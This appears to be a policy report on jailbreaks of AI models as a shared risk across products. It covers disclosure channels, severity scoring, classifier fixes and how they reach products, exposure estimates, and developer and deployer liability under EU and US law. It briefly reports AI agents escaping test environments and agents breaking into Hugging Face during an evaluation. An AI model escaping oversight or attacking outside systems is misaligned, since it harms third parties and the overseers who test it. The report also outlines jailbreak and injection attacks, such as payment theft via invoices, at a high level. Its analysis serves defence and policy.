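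Companies have more reason to pay for a substitute model, because they bear a larger share of the harm when their own product stops. That may help explain why so many use several model families, although price and performance matter too. They will still tend to buy too little backup, because some of the harm falls on others. If a hospital's appointment assistant fails for a day, its maker might lose that day's fees, while patients miss treatment.

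Large public buyers are better placed to take these wider losses into account. A national health service with 200 hospitals bears the losses of all of them when they fail together, so it could gain by spreading its purchases over two or three well-protected models. It could also ask suppliers to name the model under each product, since buying from five software firms adds no diversity if all five use GPT. And it could require suppliers to show that they can switch models by running the product on a substitute for a day.

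Competition authorities could make switching easier by challenging exclusive contracts, or terms that stop customers from moving their data and test results to another supplier. They might also stop a leading developer from buying a strong rival. A limit on market share, like the 50% that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, would be riskier. It could push buyers towards poorly protected models, and would count two models as separate even if one jailbreak worked on both. Before using such a limit for security, an authority would need evidence of how often the permitted alternatives fail together. Systemic Adversarial Robustness and similar measures can't yet provide that evidence for the leading closed models.

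## How a fix reaches the products that need it

Using different models can limit how many products a jailbreak reaches, and a fast repair limits how long it works. Someone first has to report the jailbreak to the developer, who then has to judge how serious it is, make a fix, deliver it to the products that need it and check that it works. The developer controls only some of these steps, and a delay in any of them leaves products exposed for longer.

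### Reporting a jailbreak

People who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

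OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outside researchers to find jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. Anthropic's forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent.

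These terms are a particular problem for jailbreaks that transfer. A researcher who reports one to Anthropic and then finds that it also works on GPT may not be free to tell OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the agreements ambiguous on this point, and a researcher without a lawyer may decide to keep quiet.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help criminals. But that reason weakens once the fix is in place. Under the older custom in software security, the finder stays silent for a few months, can privately warn other affected companies during that time, and then publishes.

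Anthropic follows something close to that custom for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that unlock help with cyber attacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic set up this channel after the June shutdown. It doesn't pay for reports, and the channel covers only one type of misuse on one model, but it is evidence that a developer can accept reports on much looser terms.

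Google has said that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Google relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user could complain about a particular answer but had no way to describe the method that produced it. The developer needs to know that method to fix a universal jailbreak. Google may be right that a thorough repair takes a long time, but that doesn't make the report unnecessary.

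SpaceXAI tells people to report such problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both would benefit from more open channels. However, their main complaints are based on the developers' published terms, which anyone can check.

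Researchers who dislike the official channels can publish their jailbreaks instead. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator did this with Fable 5 in June 2026. Hall blames that jailbreak for the government's order against the model, although the other accounts trace the order to Amazon's findings. Publication pressures the developer to act quickly, but anyone can use the jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

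### Warning the other developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main arrangement for passing jailbreaks between companies. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies that took part in the pilot. A company that receives a jailbreak this way may use it only for safety and security, for example to strengthen its safeguards or generate training examples.

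Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says the exchange has improved members' security, but it has not said how many jailbreaks were shared or how quickly a warning led to a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information on how much the companies use the channel.

The pilot did not include SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. This is a serious gap, because DeepSeek's newest model was the easiest to break of the seven developers' latest models in the template test, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's search. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

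Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do four jobs:

1. Accept reports all year from researchers and users, after checking who they are.
2. Grade every report on the same scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. Warn all the affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to make a fix before anyone publishes.
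4. Pay and credit the finder, and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends them.

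CNAS (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, would instead give the US government much of this work. It recommends one central place in government to receive reports of jailbreaks, assess them and decide on a response. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency meet model providers every month. A settled process would be useful after the confusion over Fable 5. But Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are among those that most need fixing, would be unlikely to give an American spy agency details of their models' weaknesses.

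Any clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it a target for attackers. Each additional company it warns would also increase the chance of a leak. It could reduce the danger by giving the full prompt only to developers whose models it has confirmed are vulnerable. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, accepting some risk of a leak is probably better than leaving most of those companies unaware.

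### Grading a jailbreak

Developers can't treat every report as an emergency, and they have often disagreed with the finder about how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a common scale with four axes for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies that helped with the draft.

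| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Help that speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works for | One technique that covers many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a running attack | Little skill with AI models needed |
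| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public |

The scores add up to one of five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain stays at level 0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors can raise the final level, for example when the developer has no way to fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

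Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero. Getting a model to find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

None of the axes measures how many products a jailbreak works in. The closest is breadth, which concerns the attacks that a jailbroken model can help with. A technique that works in ten products would get the same level as one that works in 10,000 if they were otherwise alike. That is sensible for dangerous information but a poor guide to theft, where each additional product can add another victim.

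The scale also ignores what each product can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, points out that the same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It predicts that a scale like Anthropic's will have the same problems as CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. By its account, researchers found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on those scores. The agency now considers whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of a project developing another AI severity scale, but the criticism applies whichever scale is adopted.

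In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, also in the style of CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. None of these measures how many products are exposed, unless "scope" is read very broadly, and three of the Forum's members had already helped with a scale on which breadth refers to attacks.

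0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a company that buys jailbreaks from researchers and sells security testing, considers a jailbreak's "blast radius" across models. It disregards techniques that work only on Grok, Mistral's models or Cohere's Command R, because 0DIN finds that those models break their own rules too easily. This is a useful measure of transfer between models, but it doesn't account for how many products each model supports, which may be thousands for one and only a few dozen for another.

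Developers could publish an exposure figure alongside the severity level. They know how many customers use each version of a hosted model, and often whether those customers have connected it to tools. They know less about products that use the model through a reseller, so their count would be too low. Even a rough figure would help a regulator distinguish a severe jailbreak of a little-used model from a milder one that affects half the banks.

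### Making the fix

A developer can fix a jailbreak by retraining the model or putting a classifier around it. Retraining uses examples of the jailbreak paired with refusals. This may teach the model to recognise related tricks, but it can also change how the model behaves elsewhere, so the developer has to retest the whole model before releasing it. A classifier is quicker to build and easier to withdraw if it causes problems, because it doesn't change the model.

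A classifier needs many examples to learn from, but a developer that has just received a report of a jailbreak may have only one or two. It can use an AI model to produce more by rewording the jailbreak in many ways and inserting different harmful requests. The developer then trains the classifier to distinguish these examples from harmless requests, and tests it on variations it hasn't seen.

Peng, Michael and colleagues measured how well this works in *Rapid Response* (2024). After seeing one example of each kind of jailbreak, their best classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on jailbreaks that differed more. A jailbreak that had succeeded 48% of the time would then succeed less than 0.2% of the time in the first case and less than 3.2% in the second. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite such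 methods to dispute Google's view that fixes must take a long time. However, the models in the experiment are now old, and its attackers didn't study the new classifier to find a way around it, as real attackers would.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 suggests that a well-funded developer can build and test a new classifier in under three weeks, but it is weaker evidence of how broad such a fix would be.

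Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt, Resilient Cyber reports. The proof doesn't show that the remaining jailbreaks must be easy to find, and for the best-defended models they have become much harder to find.

A classifier that catches more variations also tends to block more harmless requests. Anthropic made the safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and acknowledges that the classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier intervened and an older model took over. This single case gives no error rate, but it is the sort of mistake a wide margin would produce.

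False alarms can also build up as a developer adds fixes. If each of 20 fixes wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block about 2%. A shop that handles 10,000 customer messages a day would then have about 200 harmless ones blocked. The shop might reasonably want to test each fix before accepting it, but testing leaves its assistant exposed for longer.

### Delivering the fix

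How soon a product gets the fix depends on where its model runs and on whether the developer has built a classifier or retrained the model.

| How the product gets its model | If the fix is a classifier | If the fix is a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer, always the latest version | The developer adds it for all customers | It arrives with the next version |
| Hosted by a cloud reseller | It depends on who runs the safeguards there | It arrives when the reseller offers the new version |
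| Hosted, but kept on a fixed older version | The developer can add it around the old version | The deployer has to change versions |
| Fine-tuned copy hosted by the developer | The developer can add it around the copy | Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy has to install it | Whoever runs the copy has to replace it |

A classifier can therefore protect products that would wait months for a retrained model. Grok 4 may be an example. It was among the models that the template broke most reliably in autumn 2025, but when the independent researcher tested it again later, it answered only 11% of the harmful requests. SpaceXAI seems to have added safeguards to a model already in use, though it hasn't confirmed this. If so, deployers that had stayed on Grok 4 would have received the safeguards without installing anything.

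Developers don't always protect their older models in this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered nearly every request in the same tests, though Google had by then released several newer models that resisted better. A developer can also end the exposure by retiring an old version, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Retirement forces every remaining deployer to move, including those with good reasons to stay, so developers normally give plenty of notice. The old version remains open to attack until it is retired.

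Cloud resellers add another company between the developer and the customer. When Fable 5 returned, customers of Anthropic's own services got it first, and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait. The delay didn't expose the waiting customers to the jailbreak, because they had no access to the model. If a developer repaired a model that was still running, the same delay would leave the resellers' customers exposed.

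Fine-tuned copies are harder to repair by retraining, because the deployer's changes apply to the old parameters. The deployer has to fine-tune the retrained model on its own examples and test the result. A small firm that paid a contractor to do this once may not have the money or staff to do it again.

Open-weight models are the hardest to repair. Davies reports that they were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models, and their developers can't add a classifier to copies that other people run. Companies that host open-weight models for others can add one, and a few large hosts could protect many products this way. Updating the products protects the deployers and their customers from theft, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants dangerous information, because the attacker can keep an old copy of the model.

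### Two comparisons from ordinary software

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of what they do. Attackers could take control of a machine by getting it to record a certain line of text. The volunteers who maintain Log4j quickly released a fix, then had to release more within weeks because the first was incomplete. Most of the delay came afterwards, because Log4j was built into other companies' products. Many organisations didn't know they had it, and had to wait for each supplier to update. In 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer.

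An insurer that buys a ready-made claims assistant may also not know which model the assistant uses. If the developer hosts the model and can add a classifier, the fix reaches the insurer anyway. But if the supplier runs its own copy of Kimi or Qwen, the insurer is in much the same position as a company with Log4j in its accounting software.

The period just after a fix comes out can be dangerous. In June 2024 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, released a fix for a flaw that let attackers run their own code on some Windows servers. Working attack code was public within about a day, and within days criminals were using the flaw to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. A site owner who took a week to update could already have been attacked.

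A website owner who can't install a fix right away can take the site offline until it's installed. Deployers can take a smaller step, such as turning off an assistant's refund tool for a day while the assistant keeps answering questions. This protects against theft even when the developer has no fix ready, as long as someone warns the deployer. If a clearinghouse told only developers and governments about a jailbreak, deployers wouldn't know to take this precaution.

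### A year of exposure

The effect of slow delivery is easiest to see by counting exposed product-days, where one product vulnerable for one day counts as 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new jailbreak works in 1,000 products. Of these, 700 use the latest version of a hosted model and get a fix on day 14. Another 200 are pinned to older versions, and the fix requires a new version. All 200 stay exposed until day 14, after which the number still exposed halves every 60 days as deployers switch to the new version. The last 100 run open-weight models and never get a fix.

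The hosted products account for 700 × 14, or 9,800 product-days, and the open-weight ones for 100 × 365, or 36,500. For the fixed versions, the first 14 days contribute 200 × 14, or 2,800. After another *t* days, the number still exposed is

200 × 2<sup>−*t*/60</sup>

Adding this up over the remaining 351 days of the year gives

200 × (60 / ln 2) × (1 − 2<sup>−351/60</sup>) ≈ 17,000

so the fixed versions account for about 19,800 product-days in all.

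| Products | Exposed product-days in one year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 700 hosted, fixed on day 14 | 9,800 | 15% |
| 200 on fixed versions | about 19,800 | 30% |
| 100 on open-weight models, never fixed | 36,500 | 55% |

The total is about 66,100 product-days, compared with 365,000 if nobody fixed anything. The open-weight products are a tenth of the market but account for more than half of the exposure.

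With these figures, producing the fix sooner helps less than getting it to more products. If the developer had the fix ready on day 7, the total would fall by about 6,300, or 9%. If deployers pinned to older versions moved twice as fast, so that the number still on them halved every 30 days, the total would fall by about 8,400. If half of the open-weight products switched to a resistant model on day 90, the total would fall by 13,750, or 21%.

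A faster fix matters more if attackers strike early. All 1,000 products are exposed for the first 14 days, a total of 14,000 product-days, most of them from hosted products. Having the fix ready on day 7 would cut that total by more than a third. Attackers who learn that a fix is coming have good reason to hurry, while those who discover the jailbreak months later will find mainly neglected products still exposed.

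A product-day in a recipe assistant also counts the same as one in a banking agent, so a regulator would want to weight the figures by what each product can do. The total is of little use for assessing access to dangerous information, because as long as one of the open-weight models can give a useful answer, that answer is available on all 365 days, whatever happens to the other 900 products.

### Checking whether old jailbreaks still work

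The independent researcher whose template was tried on 23 models began reporting it to developers in September 2025, through formal channels or, where none existed, personal contacts. Some developers fixed the weakness, but others, including Google and DeepSeek, later released new models that still had it. The researcher couldn't find a way to reach every developer, so a developer that released a vulnerable model may not have received a report. But every technique in the template had been public for years, so a developer that tested its models against combinations of known techniques could have found the problem without one.

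These developers would not need to invent new defences either. The minimum safeguard standard that FAR.AI published with its leaderboard consists entirely of measures other developers already use, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

0DIN has the best published figures on how many known jailbreaks work on successive models. It runs its whole catalogue against each new model on release. Hall reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it.

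0DIN sells this kind of testing, so it gains when customers worry about old jailbreaks, but it would have had little to gain from exaggerating Anthropic's progress. The fall is also steep. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be turned into a success rate, and doesn't say how much harm each jailbreak could do. It is unclear how many of the jailbreaks 0DIN had reported to Anthropic. Some probably stopped working because Anthropic fixed them, and others because the newer models and their classifiers were stronger in general.

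A stronger model helps only the products that switch to it. A deployer that stayed on Opus 4.7 when Fable 5 came out got no benefit from the new model, although any classifier that Anthropic added around Opus 4.7 would have helped.

Deployers can check for themselves by running a saved set of old jailbreaks against the finished product whenever the model, the instructions or a filter changes. The check should include any model that takes over when the main one refuses or fails. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a coding request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, on which 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked. Opus 4.8 is less capable, so a successful jailbreak there should do less damage, but a deployer that tested only Fable 5's answers would miss it.

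## Who should pay: liability and insurance

Even if a developer fixes a jailbreak quickly, someone has to bear the losses it has already caused. Law and contracts determine who does, and they also affect how much each company spends on prevention and whether it wants to hear about jailbreaks at all.

### One theft through 300 deployers

Suppose 300 deployers offer budgeting assistants that run on the same hosted model and can make payments from customers' bank accounts. Attackers find a jailbreak and hide it in invoices that the assistants read. Before the model's developer blocks it, they take €1,000 from each of 100 customers at every deployer. The losses are €100,000 per deployer and €30 million in total.

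If there is a 20% chance of such a theft in any year, the expected loss is €6 million a year. The developer could halve the chance by running a classifier that costs €200,000 a year. Each deployer could ask customers to confirm payments to new recipients. That would cost the deployer €3,000 a year and cut its customers' losses in an attack by 80%.

The table shows what happens if each company takes a precaution only when it saves that company more in liability than it costs. All the figures are invented.

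| Who is liable | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected theft losses | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | €0 | €6.0 million | €6.0 million |
| Developer only | classifier | €0.2 million | €3.0 million | €3.2 million |
| Deployers only | payment confirmation | €0.9 million | €1.2 million | €2.1 million |
| Both, half each | both | €1.1 million | €0.6 million | €1.7 million |

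### Who can prevent the theft most cheaply

Lawyers and economists often argue that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Here both the developer and the deployers can take cheap precautions, and a rule that puts the whole loss on one of them gives the other no reason to do so.

If only the developer is liable, deployers save nothing by confirming payments. The developer could make confirmation a condition of using its model, but it would then have to check 300 products it didn't build.

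If only the deployers are liable, they all confirm payments, but the developer has no liability to avoid by building the classifier. The classifier would save the deployers a total of €600,000 a year, three times its cost. They could fund it by paying more for the model, but each would gain only €2,000, and none can easily tell whether the classifier works.

Sharing the loss makes both precautions worthwhile, and the split doesn't have to be equal. With these figures, the developer must bear more than a third of the loss but less than about five eighths. A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, could also lead both to take precautions. The customers would then bear the remaining losses.

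The case for developer liability is stronger when the harm comes from dangerous information. Confirming payments doesn't stop a customer from getting instructions for making a nerve agent, and many deployers add few safeguards.

### Who can pay when the claims arrive together

Suppose 60 of the 300 deployers are uninsured startups that can't pay €100,000 each. If only deployers are liable, the customers of those 60 lose €6 million in total, while the other customers get their money back.

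A large developer could pay the whole €30 million, but a small one might go bankrupt. If the developer alone were liable, its bankruptcy could leave all 30,000 customers with losses, including those whose deployer could easily have paid.

Joint and several liability protects customers best because they can claim the full amount from either company, and they go unpaid only if both companies fail. The developer's half share of the €30 million would be €15 million, but it would have to pay another €3 million if the 60 startups couldn't pay their halves.

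If neither is liable, each customer loses €1,000. Many companies could absorb a loss of that size, but it would leave some of these customers unable to pay the rent.

### What each rule does to reporting

A deployer that is liable for thefts has good reason to tell the developer about strange payments, because a quick fix reduces the deployer's losses. A developer that isn't liable has less reason to respond quickly, though it still risks damaging its reputation and losing customers.

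When only the developer is liable, it wants to fix the jailbreak but may not want a record of when it first knew about it. Deployers then have less reason to look for thefts, because the developer will pay for them. When both are liable, both want the fix, but each may hold back logs that reveal its own mistakes. When neither is liable, they can keep records without fear of liability but don't save money by acting on them.

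### Whether EU law would return the money

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), covers software however customers get it and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report. Most of the 300 deployers would therefore count as manufacturers.

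The customers probably still couldn't use the directive to get their money back. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Financial loss alone doesn't give anyone a claim. ActuIA reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses.

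The directive leaves other legal routes open. EU payment rules generally require banks to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, though a bank might argue that the customer authorised whatever the assistant did. Customers could also sue the deployer for breach of contract or under national negligence law.

If the attackers also delete the customers' personal documents and each customer has to spend €300 to recover them, the directive covers that cost, €9 million in total, but probably not the stolen €30 million. A customer who could restore the documents from a free backup would have no claim for them. Someone who developed a medically recognised illness after the theft could claim for treatment and lost income, but probably not for the stolen savings.

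Only individuals can claim compensation. A small company whose account the attackers emptied would have to rely on other law.

### When a jailbreak counts as a defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A security weakness can make it defective, and a warning isn't enough to make an unsafe product safe. But a product isn't defective just because a better one exists or because its maker later improved it. Customers therefore couldn't prove a defect just by showing that somebody once jailbroke the model. Their case would be stronger if other developers had long since blocked the same technique.

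The thieves' part in the harm doesn't reduce the companies' liability. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a third party who exploits a security weakness. A customer's carelessness can reduce the companies' liability, for instance if the customer failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

A customer can claim from the deployer as maker of the product, and from the developer if its model was a defective component that made the product defective. Either may have to pay in full and then seek a contribution from the other. The developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions. It might argue this if the deployer designed an assistant that could pay strangers without confirmation.

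Fine-tuning can move responsibility to the deployer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes its manufacturer, unless the damage came from a part that the change didn't affect. How much fine-tuning counts as substantial will probably often be disputed.

The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer couldn't use the defence by ignoring reports of a flaw. The defence would rarely cover jailbreaks built from published techniques, but it might cover a new kind of jailbreak. A developer that still controls the model also can't escape liability by showing that the product became unsafe only after release because it lacked a security update.

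The rules on evidence favour customers. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can still present evidence to the contrary.

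The directive's preamble allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts applied this to products that run the same version of a model, the first successful claim would make later claims much easier. Courts might instead decide that 300 products with different instructions and tools are not a series.

### An uneven start

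The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, though a substantial update after the 2026 date can count as a new product. For a while, two customers of the same deployer might therefore have different rights, depending on which version of the assistant they used.

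Each country also has to write the directive into its own law. Lawyers at Covington found that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted such laws by August 2026, while eight countries had published bills (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, updated in 2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

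Differences in national law could affect a jailbreak case. Freeman and colleagues found that Germany's draft keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects and Finland's doesn't. Denmark's draft would also make distributors liable, which might include companies that resell access to a model, unless they can show they weren't careless.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault under national law, which people with drained accounts would need to do. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act sets duties for companies, but it doesn't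 compensate people who lose their savings. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, who supported the directive, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, a category based on the models' advanced capabilities and possible effects on society. These developers must test their models against attacks and document the tests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* also lists duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, these duties continue after release and apply whether the developer offers the model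 alone or as part of a product.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. Article 55 took effect in August 2025, so it would remain in place.

The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company can break the ban without intending its system to make such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical changes, which describes most jailbreaks. When someone observes or reports such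 a method, the company must take reasonable steps to correct it.

This ban wouldn't help the customers in the 300-deployer case, but legislators could use it as a template for laws on other serious harms. It requires companies to respond reasonably to reported jailbreaks but doesn't require perfect safeguards, and it takes into account how a company distributes its system, including open-source releases.

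The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The EU can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

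The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, twenty times the loss in the 300-deployer case. That could be a stronger incentive than any lawsuit, but customers would receive none of the money. A jailbreak also doesn't prove the developer broke the law, since the developer may have tested thoroughly and still missed the weakness.

The AI Office could open its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, as early as this month, according to a Bloomberg report that Faisal cites. The cases would concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and reached outside organisations, not jailbreaks by customers. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such escapes.

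### The American route

In the United States, customers would rely mainly on state law. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss.

The developer could reply that the thieves caused the loss. American courts often accept this defense, but generally not when the crime was foreseeable and was the danger that made the company's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock on a building's front door, for example, may be liable for a burglary.

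A leading developer would find it hard to call jailbreaks unforeseeable. OpenAI reported that government testers had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing. The customers would still have to show that reasonable care would have stopped this jailbreak. Their claim might also fail because many state courts don't let people recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim against a company they have no contract with. The customers have a contract with the deployer but probably not with the developer.

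California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case could show how much a court expects a developer to foresee. But OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during an evaluation, without a jailbreak, so a ruling against the company might not settle whether a developer is liable when a criminal gets past a model's safeguards.

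Illinois legislators have considered a bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with the most advanced models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 but backed away after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, which a company spokesperson called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

A law that limits developers' liability would protect them in exactly the events where many people are harmed at once. It would shift more of the losses, without reducing them, to deployers, their insurers or the victims, who can't improve the model. The stronger argument for a limit is that one event could otherwise bankrupt a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. A cap that applied only to developers who met a demanding safety standard would deal with that problem and leave victims with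 fewer uncompensated losses than a cap for all developers.

### What contracts change

Contracts between businesses can undo much of the effect of liability law. Suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid them over the previous year. Suppose each of the 300 deployers pays the developer €6,000 a year under such a cap. A deployer that refunded €100,000 to its customers could recover at most €6,000 from the developer. The developer would pay no more than €1.8 million of the €30 million, or 6%. Halving the 20% chance of that bill would save the developer €180,000 a year, which is less than the €200,000 the classifier costs.

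A contract can also require the deployer to reimburse the developer for claims about the deployer's product, such as compensation the developer pays to a customer. If both clauses are valid, a law that makes the two companies share the loss can work almost like one that makes only the deployer liable.

The EU directive stops companies from using contracts to limit their liability to the people they harm. It mostly leaves national law to decide how the companies split the compensation between them, but it explicitly allows small software makers to agree with the company using their software that it won't seek to recover that compensation from them. A startup that sells a filter to a bank could use that provision, but a developer the size of OpenAI couldn't.

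Deployers that want to preserve the developer's incentive to fix jailbreaks could negotiate a higher liability cap for losses from known, unfixed ones. A large bank may have the bargaining power to get this, but a small app maker that accepts standard terms online probably doesn't.

### Why insurers fear a single event

Insurance could solve the problem of the 60 startups that can't pay, and it could also encourage precautions. If an insurer covers a deployer's €100,000 loss and the developer has no classifier, payment confirmation cuts the expected claim from €20,000 a year to €4,000. The insurer could therefore take thousands of euros off the premium of a deployer that spends €3,000 on payment confirmation.

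But an insurer depends on most of its customers not claiming at the same time. The same event can also trigger several policies at one company. Suppose each deployer's crime policy pays €100,000 for the stolen money, its cyber policy pays €40,000 for investigators, and its professional liability policy pays €60,000 for lawyers. An insurer that sold all three policies to all 300 deployers would owe €60 million, twice the amount stolen. If different departments sold the policies, the insurer may not have noticed the total.

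Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to protect themselves. Suppose the insurer's reinsurance covers losses above €5 million from any one event, counting only the €30 million that the insurer pays under the crime policies. If all the thefts count as one event, the insurer pays €5 million and the reinsurer €25 million. If they count as 300 events of €100,000 each, none reaches €5 million and the insurer pays everything. If attackers reworded a jailbreak several times over three weeks, the insurer and reinsurer could dispute which count applies, so the reinsurance contract needs to specify in advance whether losses from a shared model count as one event.

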